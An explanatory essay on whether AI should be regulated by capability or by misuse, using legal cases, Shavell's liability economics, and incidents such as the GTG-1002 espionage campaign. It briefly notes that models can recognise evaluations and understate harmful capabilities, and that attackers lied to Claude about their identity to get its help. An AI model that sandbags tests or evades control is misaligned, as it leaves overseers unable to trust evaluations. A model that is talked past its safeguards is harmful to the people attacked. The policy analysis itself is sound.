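# Regulating AI by capability or by misuse, and how much regulators need to understand

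## What is the difference between regulating capability and regulating misuse?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws and rules that governments apply to AI systems and to the people who build and use them. To reduce AI-assisted break-ins to computer networks, for example, a government can restrict the systems that are good at breaking in, or it can leave those systems unrestricted and prosecute the intruders.

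The debate over regulating AI by capability or by misuse concerns both what the law should regulate and how much the regulator must know about the technology to do it well. These two questions depend on each other. A prosecutor can convict a blackmailer without knowing how a language model works, but an official deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs some way to find out what it can do.

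### The basic terms

A *capability* is something an AI system can do when someone tries to get it to, whatever that person intends. *Misuse* is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse similarly and note that the definition excludes accidents and incompetent use. They also concede that people disagree about what counts as harmful, which makes the term political in borderline cases.

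Many of the capabilities that worry governments are *dual-use*, meaning they are useful for protective or ordinary work and also for attack. Computer security has long had this problem. Developers built the programs Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel for legitimate security testing, and criminals later adopted them, as Becker's Hospital Review noted in *Anthropic’s Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*.

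A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

*Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They usually leave the capability in place but make it harder for users to access. Users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Anderljung and Hazell point out that deleting a few lines of code disabled the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced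 actor could get it to do with further training, rather than by its behaviour at release. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold.

### Where a rule can attach

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer makes such a system. The developer first collects and cleans training data, and can remove dangerous material at this point. In pre-training, the developer trains the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it its broad abilities. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower examples and feedback. A legislature could write a rule for any of these steps. It could require developers to filter out data on pathogens, control who buys the chips, or require an evaluation before anyone outside the company gets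 access.

The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters, to make an AI *system*. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, is a system. Legal duties depend on this distinction. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) cites the AlienChat case in China, where a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because the components they had built around the model had elicited the obscene output. The paper also collects definitions from laws, standards and academic papers, with 83 for "AI system" and related terms but only 43 for "AI model", and finds that the boundary between model and system is often unclear. A law that gives different duties to model providers and system providers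 can therefore leave both unsure which duties apply to them.

The next stage is release, when a developer that publishes the model's weights gives up control of it. A developer that instead sells access through its own servers can still check who its customers are, keep records, block requests and close accounts, and a government can require any of this. After release, some people use the system to do harm, and platforms, police and courts deal with the results.

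In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell call the path from capability to harm to response the "Misuse Chain". They illustrate it with pornographic deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. A company can block its image generator from producing sexual pictures, which restricts the capability. A social media platform can detect the images and stop users from sharing them, which limits the harm. A court can punish the person who made them.

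### Four kinds of rule

A *capability-based rule* applies to a system because of what it can do, or because of a stand-in for that, such as the computing power used to train it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

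A *use-based rule* puts duties on lawful but risky applications. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required companies to write impact assessments wherever an AI system could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or medical care. Under such rules, the same model can be exempt in one use and regulated in another. Whiteford's *AI Regulation is Moving from Models to Moments*, a law firm's note on US state laws, contrasts a model that staff use for internal drafting with the same model when consumers interact with it.

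A *misuse-based rule* forbids or punishes harmful conduct, whatever tool the offender used. For example, US law punishes unauthorised access to computer networks with up to ten years in prison, whether or not the hacker used an AI model.

An *entity-based rule* applies to developers based on their characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They compare this approach to banking regulation, where an institution's size often decides which rules it faces. They contrast it with drug law, which focuses on individual products.

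In all of these approaches, who a rule covers is a separate question from what it requires. A capability-based rule might require only a public notice, or it might require a licence. A statute could also mix approaches by covering every developer that has trained at least one sufficiently large model, then regulating the developer's staff vetting and internal governance, which have little to do with the particular model.

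People often confuse use-based and misuse-based rules, probably because both sound like the alternative to regulating the technology itself. Dean Ball distinguished them in May 2024 in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. That day, OpenAI had demonstrated a model guessing a man's mood through a phone camera. A use-based rule in the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A school that has ChatGPT guess from a pupil's face that he is upset might therefore break the law, even if the pupil comes to no harm, although a teacher could lawfully make the same guess. Under the misuse-based approach that Ball preferred, which he calls "conduct-level" regulation, the school's use of ChatGPT would be lawful, and the law would prohibit fraud, theft and other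 conduct that is wrong with or without AI.

Regulating use and regulating misuse are easily confused. The investment firm a16z, which has a stake in the outcome because it backs AI start-ups, asks governments to regulate AI use and not AI development. But its examples are a criminal who commits fraud with AI or shares intimate images without consent, so the rule it describes is based on misuse.

Confusing rules on use with rules on conduct matters in practice because the two affect very different numbers of people. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the wording of the Texas bill might have required an employer who merely advertised a job on social media to have a risk plan for the platform's algorithm. Fraud law, which regulates conduct, requires no paperwork from that employer. But the distinction does not settle whether frontier developers should be singled out for oversight. Sam Hammond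 of the Foundation for American Innovation, whose complaint about sprawling use-based rules had prompted Ball's post, replied that he too preferred rules on conduct to rules on use, but that this did not affect the case for such oversight.

### Before the harm and after it

Some rules apply before anyone is harmed. A licence requirement forbids an activity until an official approves it. Operators of nuclear power plants, for example, need a licence for each site and face continuous inspection afterwards. A testing requirement requires the developer to run evaluations and perhaps hand over the results. A standard sets out how to do the work, such as how securely to store a model's weights. Other rules apply after the harm, when the state prosecutes the offender or victims sue for damages.

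Misuse-based rules mostly apply after the misuse and the other kinds mostly before it, but there are exceptions. SB 1047 would have required safety plans in advance and also let California's attorney general seek damages from developers whose lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Criminal law also covers failed attempts, so police can act before anyone is harmed. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of an incompetent assassin, whom prosecutors can still charge with attempted murder. Liability also changes behaviour in advance. US law limits what a cardholder owes after credit card fraud, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security.

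### One model, a hospital and an extortionist

Suppose a model can find software flaws that would let an outsider in. A hospital's security team runs it against the server that holds patient records, finds a flaw and asks the software vendor to fix it. This kind of authorised attack is called *penetration testing*. An extortionist runs the same model against the same server, finds the same flaw, copies the records and threatens to publish them unless the hospital pays. Both might type Anderljung and Hazell's example question, "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?", and no one could tell from the wording which of them was asking.

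Both users are realistic. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its programming tool Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, and extort them. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. The newspaper relied on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees its products and its vigilance.

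In 2026, Anthropic gave some defenders, mostly large technology and security companies, early access to Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, the chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida complained that healthcare appeared to be missing from the list. *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), a bulletin from Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share security warnings, judged that the model let non-experts carry out complex attacks on their own.

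A capability-based rule would apply to the developer. If the model scored above some level in an evaluation of its attack skills, the developer might have to withhold it or offer it only to customers it had vetted. The extortionist would lose easy access, and so would the hospital unless the rule allowed access for defenders and the hospital passed the vetting. If the weights were already public, the rule would come too late to affect either of them.

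A use-based rule could require anyone who runs AI tools on clinical systems to assess the risks first and keep records. That might prevent an accident, such as a scan that disables a system during a shift. It would do very little about extortion, because an extortionist would not comply.

A misuse-based rule distinguishes the two users most clearly. The hospital authorised its own test and has done nothing wrong. The extortionist has committed unauthorised access and extortion, which are offences whatever tool he uses. But somebody has to identify and catch him, and by then he may already have the records.

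An entity-based rule would not apply directly to either user. It might require a developer above the spending threshold to show how it protects the model from theft, and to disclose major new capabilities when it discovers them. A smaller company whose model was just as good at finding flaws could fall outside the rule.

For the official in charge, these are four quite different jobs:

| Kind of rule | Who carries the duty | When it applies | What the official must know |
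|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based | The developer | Before release, and again after major changes | What the model can do, how far to trust the test, how easily users could remove the safeguards |
| Use-based | The hospital | Before and during use | How hospitals run such tools and what could go wrong for patients |
| Misuse-based | The extortionist | After an attempt or a theft | Who entered the network, whether they had permission, what the digital evidence proves |
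| Entity-based | The large developer | Continuously, once it passes the spending line | What the developer spends, and how well it manages its risks |

### What an official has to understand

The phrase "technical understanding" covers three sorts of knowledge, and a person can easily have one without the others.

The most familiar kind of knowledge a regulator might need is how AI systems work. An official who lacks it may think that a developer can recall a published model, or that only the owner of an enormous data centre can produce a strong one. Bengio and colleagues describe a shortcut called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a more powerful one; some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Even specialists have a poor understanding of models' inner workings.

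Designing a good evaluation is a separate skill from understanding how models are trained. If the test questions were in the training data, the score will be too high, and a narrow test may be a poor measure of performance in real work. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore lists as a research priority evaluations that still work when a model can detect the test and may understate its harmful capabilities.

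Regulators also need to know the field that the rule affects, which AI expertise does not teach them. For the flaw-finding model, that field is computer security in hospitals. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and a hospital cannot casually switch off a clinical system for repairs. It has to wait for outside vendors to repair much of its software, and some older products will never be repaired. Executives told Becker's Hospital Review how they were adapting. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia was arranging same-day windows for installing repairs, and the chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland thought that code might soon change every night. In August, Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2026) reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was seeking advice on revising its National Vulnerability Database, a shared reference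 for the field, in response to AI. An official who knew none of this could easily think that delaying the hospital's access to the model by a month was a harmless precaution.

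## Why do many argue that the law should target misuse?

Many people argue that the law should target misuse because the same model output can be used for good or harm. A hospital's security team and an extortionist, for example, can ask a model the same question and get the same answer, so supporters of this approach want the law to deal with what each does next. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, points out that electricity, aviation and teenage drivers are risky too, so the harder question is where the risk arises and whether a rule targets that point. Supporters of misuse-based rules place the risk in the act rather than the tool, for several reasons, some much better than others.

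### Harm depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text of the email might mention only an urgent deadline and an attached file, and marketing departments send persuasive emails every day. The harm comes from the attachment or the web page behind the link, which the criminal never has to show to the model. A developer that wanted its model to refuse to write any phishing email would therefore have to make it refuse to write emails at all.

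Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples of the same problem. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. They cite social media research finding that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary synthetic biology, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. In their view, developers who rely on refusals will block many innocent users and still miss many criminals. They argue that the main defences should instead be where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses to stop phishing.

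They allow a few exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they want models to refuse to produce it. They originally listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person shown has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images.

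That concession weakens their argument. A developer who cannot tell good requests from bad ones can still refuse both, and whether this is sensible depends on the value of the good requests and the harm the bad ones could do. Refusing to write any emails would be absurd, but refusing to help anyone except vetted laboratories with the riskiest work on pathogens would inconvenience far fewer people and might prevent far greater harm. Cullen O'Keefe made a similar reply in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), arguing that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

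The argument from context also works better for some dangers than for others. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its setting, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Research on frontier models also covers dangers that are not tied to any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control, which is a concern whatever the customer intends.

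A commentary in Fortune (2026) used the argument from context to object to testing before release. It argued that to certify a model, a regulator would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that did not yet exist. It proposed continuous evaluation in real use instead, which is still oversight of AI systems and goes well beyond prosecuting criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor would also regulate companies, by requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Their argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a single test can show a model is safe, but it does not establish that the law should ignore developers.

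### No developer can guarantee harmless use

In April 2024, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard (2024) made a related argument against California's SB 1047 in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He compared a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, whose developers cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. If the law made developers liable for what other people did with general-purpose tools, he argued, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could make them. He also thought the bill would reduce safety, because fewer outside experts would be able to look for problems in open models and a few large companies would become single points of failure. Howard develops open-source AI software, so he had a stake in the outcome.

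Two months later, in *Politicians can't change math* (2024), he made the stronger claim that nobody can give an assurance that a released model won't cause harm, because other people can change it. He read the bill as demanding the impossible, since developers would have had to assure the state, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even if someone altered up to 25% of its weights.

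Howard is right that nobody could honestly give such a guarantee, but this is a weak objection to a duty to take care. Car makers must fit working brakes even though they cannot guarantee that nobody will drive their cars into a crowd. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the final version of SB 1047 would have required safety plans and reasonable care.

In a commentary, LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, started from the same uncertainty as Howard but reached the opposite conclusion, that developers should hold back if they cannot be confident that a model is incapable of enormous damage in the wrong hands. LawAI accepted that this might substantially inhibit open-source development but thought the risk justified it. The two sides mostly disagree about how likely such damage is, and the fact that people can alter models does not settle that.

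Howard's proposal also differs from punishing misuse. He wanted to regulate the use of AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, which would do little about the extortionist.

Other people treat the generality of these models as a reason to regulate the models themselves. Jeremie Harris, who works on AI security, told Canadian legislators that nobody can count all the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, which people might use in healthcare today and in space exploration tomorrow, as openparliament.ca records. He thought this made regulating one use at a time a losing game of whac-a-mole, at least for the most extreme risks. This is a good objection to a long list of regulated uses, but it is less effective against a law on fraud or murder, which already covers methods that legislators never imagined.

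### Copying and free speech

Once a developer has published a model, others can copy it at almost no cost. A licence requirement then restricts companies that obey the law but does little to stop anyone else. A February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum argued against model licences partly for this reason, and proposed risk tiers and chokepoints instead. Risk tiers usually impose duties on lawful applications, as in the EU's AI Act, so such a scheme goes further than punishing misuse.

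The objection about copying applies only once a model is public. Before release, the regulator's job is much easier because there are few companies to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that five to ten US firms were producing frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If copying makes control after release hopeless, that is a reason to act before release or not at all, although acting early helps less if open-weight models soon catch up.

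In the United States, a ban on publishing models would also raise a First Amendment problem, because the amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

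Model weights are a harder case than source code. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but a person can learn very little from reading billions of numbers. Someone who publishes weights could still argue that other researchers study and build on them. It is unclear how US courts would rule, and a legislature that banned publication should expect years of litigation.

The free-speech objection is much weaker against other capability-based rules. A duty to store weights securely, for example, doesn't stop a developer from publishing what it wants. Laws against misuse usually avoid this objection too, since US courts do not treat fraud or extortion as protected speech.

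### Much of the harm is already illegal

The simplest argument for targeting misuse is that most of the necessary laws already exist. a16z points out that a murderer is liable whatever weapon he used, and that lawmakers don't respond to hammer attacks by writing separate laws on how to make hammers. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that established law, including property rights and criminal penalties, is as ready for today's technology as it was for earlier technology, and that new inventions tend to provoke wonder, then fear, then regulation.

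Legislators also need less technical knowledge under this approach. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that standards of conduct change slowly, whereas an official who polices uses of AI has to keep up with a fast-changing technology. A judge who understands fraud doesn't need to relearn it each time a company releases a model, although an investigator trying to find the fraudster may need to learn a good deal about the technology.

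The comparison with hammers fails when a tool makes wrongdoing easy on a large scale. A commentary in Just Security on deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, argued that blaming individual users was not enough. In several areas, the law already applies to more than the individual wrongdoer's actions. Product liability covers dangerous design choices, and financial regulation deals with costs that firms impose on outsiders. A developer that makes it easy for thousands of people to produce unlawful images has also made a design choice.

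Laws also have to be enforced. Ray Sun (2026), whose essay draws on the Global AI Regulation Tracker, found that countries had converged on rules for synthetic media, such as deepfakes, but not on enforcing them, and that privacy, data protection and cyber cases dominated enforcement. This is some evidence against relying on existing law, but it doesn't show how often offenders are convicted. A prosecutor might charge the maker of a deepfake under an old harassment law, and a count of enforcement under the new rules could leave that case out. To judge deterrence properly, one would want to know how many AI-assisted offences police investigated and how many of those ended in a conviction.

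Punishment also comes too late for some victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage operation that used Claude and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A conviction would not make those records secret again. A court also cannot collect full compensation from an offender who has no money, which is a standard economic reason for acting before harm occurs.

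### A test of deterrence: GTG-1002

The threat of prison can only deter people who think they might get caught. An espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 shows how hard it can be to catch them. Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, an interested party.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, detected by the company in mid-September 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In the ten days after detecting the operation, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with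 authorities. The report mentions no arrests.

Anthropic blamed the hacking campaign on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets matched what he would expect the Chinese Ministry of State Security to want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had further evidence that he could not share.

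US criminal law already covered break-ins of this kind. But if Anthropic had identified the attackers correctly, American prosecutors had little chance of trying them. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and a government is unlikely to punish its own spies for following orders.

Anthropic was able to close the accounts because the attackers were using a model on its servers. The operators had lied to the model about who they were, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that misuse is easier to find by reviewing an account's history than by judging each request. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no account to close.

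Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said in CyberScoop that she would have expected Chinese state hackers to build their own tool, because an American company was likely to detect them. She suggested that they may have wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. If so, the threat of exposure could hardly have deterred them. This is speculation, but it shows how little outsiders know about the attackers' motives.

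Security researchers had more basic doubts. Murray (2025) noted in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave the company credit for disclosing the attack but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated.

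Some critics went further and called the account "made up", BleepingComputer (2025) reported in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*. A consultant quoted by The Stack complained that the account gave no clue about how Anthropic had identified the attackers. A day after publication, Anthropic also had to correct its online summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. The true figure was thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

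None of this shows that the campaign was invented. Klein himself told CyberScoop that people had built the attack software and reviewed Claude's work, and that Claude mainly let a human operator do what might otherwise have taken a team of about ten. But the doubts matter for enforcing a law against misuse, because a prosecutor has to persuade a court that particular people carried out the attack, and evidence of office hours and a quiet holiday would not be enough. The necessary evidence may be in a company's private logs, which officials need the legal power to obtain and the skill to interpret.

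By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that the same way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some of these attackers are easier to catch than others. One French-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, had exposed his own server's address and several access credentials, which gives police leads to follow. But in related break-ins, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks, so the account he used belonged to one of his victims.

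Anthropic also said that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against such work. Restricting capability may have succeeded where deterrence had failed, but attackers may instead have avoided those models because older ones were good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

It is also hard to judge deterrence from cases like these, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and they necessarily involve people whom the law failed to deter. Someone who considered extortion but was put off by the risk of prison would not appear in any threat report. GTG-1002 is good evidence that criminal law does little to stop state-backed spies, but much weaker evidence of how it affects ordinary criminals.

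### Does targeting misuse mean watching everyone?

In 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, argued that regulating technology leaves people freer than regulating what they do with it. In a passage that Ball quoted in Hyperdimensional, he wrote that a government that regulates use has to check on everyone's use of everything, which would mean lots of paperwork for people and would naturally end in "universal surveillance". If the law instead puts the duties on the AI developer, he argued, everyone else can use the product as they like.

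Ball replied that Mowshowitz had overlooked rules on conduct, such as the ban on fraud. In the comments on the Hyperdimensional post, Ball also disputed that regulating models would be a light touch. He thought that requiring officials to approve models in advance, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with reactors, would be the heaviest option and could create a central planning agency. He expected such an agency to end up regulating uses anyway.

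Ball was right that Mowshowitz's objection applies mainly to use-based rules. But misuse-based rules still require some surveillance, because someone has to notice the misuse. Anthropic noticed it in the GTG-1002 case by monitoring its customers. If the law required every host to do this, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, companies would also examine the activity of hospitals and many other innocent users. A capability-based rule that relied on monitoring would have the same drawback. A rule that kept a dangerous capability out of the public version of a model would need less monitoring, but innocent users would lose the capability too.

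Ball and Mowshowitz had already argued about how officials would apply a law like SB 1047. Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* quotes Mowshowitz's complaint that critics of such bills imagine officials enforcing every word, when in practice they use discretion. Ball answered that anyone who had tried to build an American nuclear power plant knew how literally officials could apply the rules. If officials did use discretion, he asked whose would be decisive, and he feared that politics would influence it. That is a fair worry about a new agency with broad powers. But prosecutors have discretion too, so relying on criminal law reduces the problem only to the extent that courts have already settled what counts as fraud or extortion.

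In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz wrote that regulation is more necessary the more capable a model is. Even in 2024, Ball accepted temporary reporting requirements for the largest models. A year later, he and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest developers in advance, while noting that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material were already illegal. They argued that one of the main tasks of such regulation, perhaps the most important for now, was to help the government and the public understand the risks. Criminal law does little to help with this, because investigations usually begin only after someone has tried to do harm.

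## When is it better to restrict a capability than to punish its misuse?

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard economic analysis of when the law should step in before anyone is harmed. It compares two ways of controlling accidents. Under *liability*, people decide for themselves how careful to be but must pay for any harm they cause. Under *safety regulation*, they must take certain precautions before anything goes wrong. Shavell identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes the harm could pay for it, whether that person might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

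Shavell's analysis of accidents applies directly to a developer whose carelessness lets a criminal misuse its model. He later extended the analysis to criminals, who cause harm deliberately.

### Shavell's four factors

People often know more than officials do about the risks they create. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of cutting down a tree in one's backyard. No agency could say how likely the tree is to hit the neighbour's garage, but an owner who would have to pay for the damage has a reason to work it out. Regulation makes more sense when everyone knows about the danger, as with speeding past a school, or when the agency has expertise that the public lacks. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, imagines an insecticide that the state knows is carcinogenic but its users do not,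 so the threat of a lawsuit can't make them more careful.

The less officials know compared with the people they would regulate, the weaker the case for restricting a capability before any harm occurs. With frontier AI, each side may know things the other doesn't. Developers have tested their own models and know how their safeguards work, while regulators cannot verify companies' safety claims, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier development. But an intelligence agency may know much more than a developer about which groups are trying to make a biological weapon.

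Liability also works badly when the injurer can't pay. Someone with $10,000 has no more to lose from a $1 million judgment than from a $10,000 one, so the larger judgment doesn't make him more careful. Lawyers call such a person *judgment-proof*. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might depend on their investors' willingness to put in more money. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the subject.

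His figures are from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and noted that it was growing fast. The company may therefore have since become able to pay for bigger harms, though perhaps not for a pandemic. An extortionist who misuses a model usually can't pay for anything close to the harm he does.

Trout also expected frontier developers to take too little care because they are racing for market share, they must pay for safety research that also benefits competitors, and their founders are overconfident. To his own surprise, he gave these reasons more weight than developers' inability to pay damages. If he is right, liability may not make even a rich developer careful enough.

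An injurer who can pay still has little to fear if nobody sues him. Shavell's examples are harms that appear decades later, harms spread so thinly that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue, and harms that are hard to trace, such as a lung cancer that might have come from a workplace or from X-rays. Cyberattackers may also be in countries that won't hand them over, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

Liability tends to be cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only when someone is harmed, whereas a regulator also has to check on people who would never have caused harm. Shavell guessed in his 2003 chapter that penalising all behaviour that might cause an ordinary accident would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as penalising only the behaviour that does. This difference matters a great deal for a rule that covers every business using AI, but much less for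 one that covers only the five to ten US firms producing frontier models.

### Using both

In Shavell's model, the regulator knows the average risk but not the risk that each person creates, so it has to set the same standard for everyone. In his example, each person could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on precautions. This is too much for the safer half and too little for the rest. Liability works better than this standard when everyone has assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

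Combining regulation with liability was often better still. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a suit, the best standard fell to $70, because the fear of being sued made most people spend more than that. Regulation can then serve as a minimum, and a regulator that can't tell who poses more risk does less damage by setting it low. Shavell also uses this to explain why complying with safety rules generally doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit.

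Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, partly disagree. Courts make mistakes, and the fear of being wrongly ordered to pay damages can deter firms from useful activities. They argue that when an activity is valuable enough, a regulator's clearance should protect the firm from damages. This protection would make the regulator's competence matter even more, because if an ill-informed agency cleared a dangerous model, the victims would lose their claim to compensation.

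### From accidents to crimes

When harm is deliberate, the state can prevent the act, punish the act, or punish only the harm. Shavell's 2003 chapter applies the same factors to this choice. If the police can't tell whether a man with a gun will threaten anyone, it may be best to let people carry guns and punish those who brandish them. If people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, it may be best to put up a fence. Like the fence, a restriction on an AI capability also works on people the police would never catch. But few people need to get into a reservoir, whereas hospitals and software companies have good reasons to want a model that finds security flaws.

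Punishing a risky act, whether or not it causes harm, can also deter people who are too poor to pay for the harm. Suppose a man would gain 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 of harm. He must have at least 500 to lose for the threat to offset his gain if he pays only when the harm occurs, but only 50 if he pays for the act itself. This is one reason to punish attempted crimes, though deterrence still depends on catching the offender.

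### A worked example

An example with invented numbers, all in millions of dollars, shows how much a regulator's ignorance matters. Suppose a developer can spend *x* on precautions against a disaster that would do harm *h*. The chance of the disaster is 0.1e^(−x), so it is 10% with no precautions, and each extra million cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. The total cost to society is the spending plus the expected harm:

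x + 0.1e^(−x) × h

More spending is worthwhile until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. This happens when 0.1e^(−x) × h = 1, so the best level of spending is x = ln(0.1h), where ln is the natural logarithm.

If the harm from a disaster is 1,000, the best amount to spend is ln(100), or about 4.6. This reduces the chance of disaster to 0.1%, which leaves an expected harm of 1 and a total cost of about 5.6.

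Now suppose the developer faces only liability. It has assets of 50, and courts would hold it liable half the time, so it expects a disaster to cost it 25 rather than 1,000. It therefore minimises x + 0.1e^(−x) × 25 and spends only ln(2.5), or about 0.9. The chance of disaster is 4%, the expected harm is 40 and the total cost is 40.9.

Suppose instead that a regulator sets the level of spending but estimates the harm at 100 when it is really 1,000. It requires spending of ln(10), or about 2.3. The chance of disaster is then 1%, so the expected harm is 10 and the total cost is 12.3. Even with the regulator's tenfold error, this is less than a third of the total cost under liability.

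For a harm of 20, the best amount to spend on precaution is ln(2), or 0.7, which brings the total cost of precaution and expected harm to 1.7. Under liability, the developer could pay in full but escapes liability half the time, so it expects to lose only 10 if the harm occurs. Precaution would never save it more than it spends, so it spends nothing, and the total cost is the expected harm of 2.0. A regulator who overestimates the harm tenfold, at 200, requires the developer to spend ln(20), or 3.0. That nearly eliminates the risk but raises the total cost to 3.1.

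| | Spending | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm of 1,000** | | | | |
| Best possible | 4.6 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Liability | 0.9 | 4% | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| Regulator who thinks the harm is 100 | 2.3 | 1% | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| **Harm of 20** | | | | |
| Best possible | 0.7 | 5% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Liability | 0 | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
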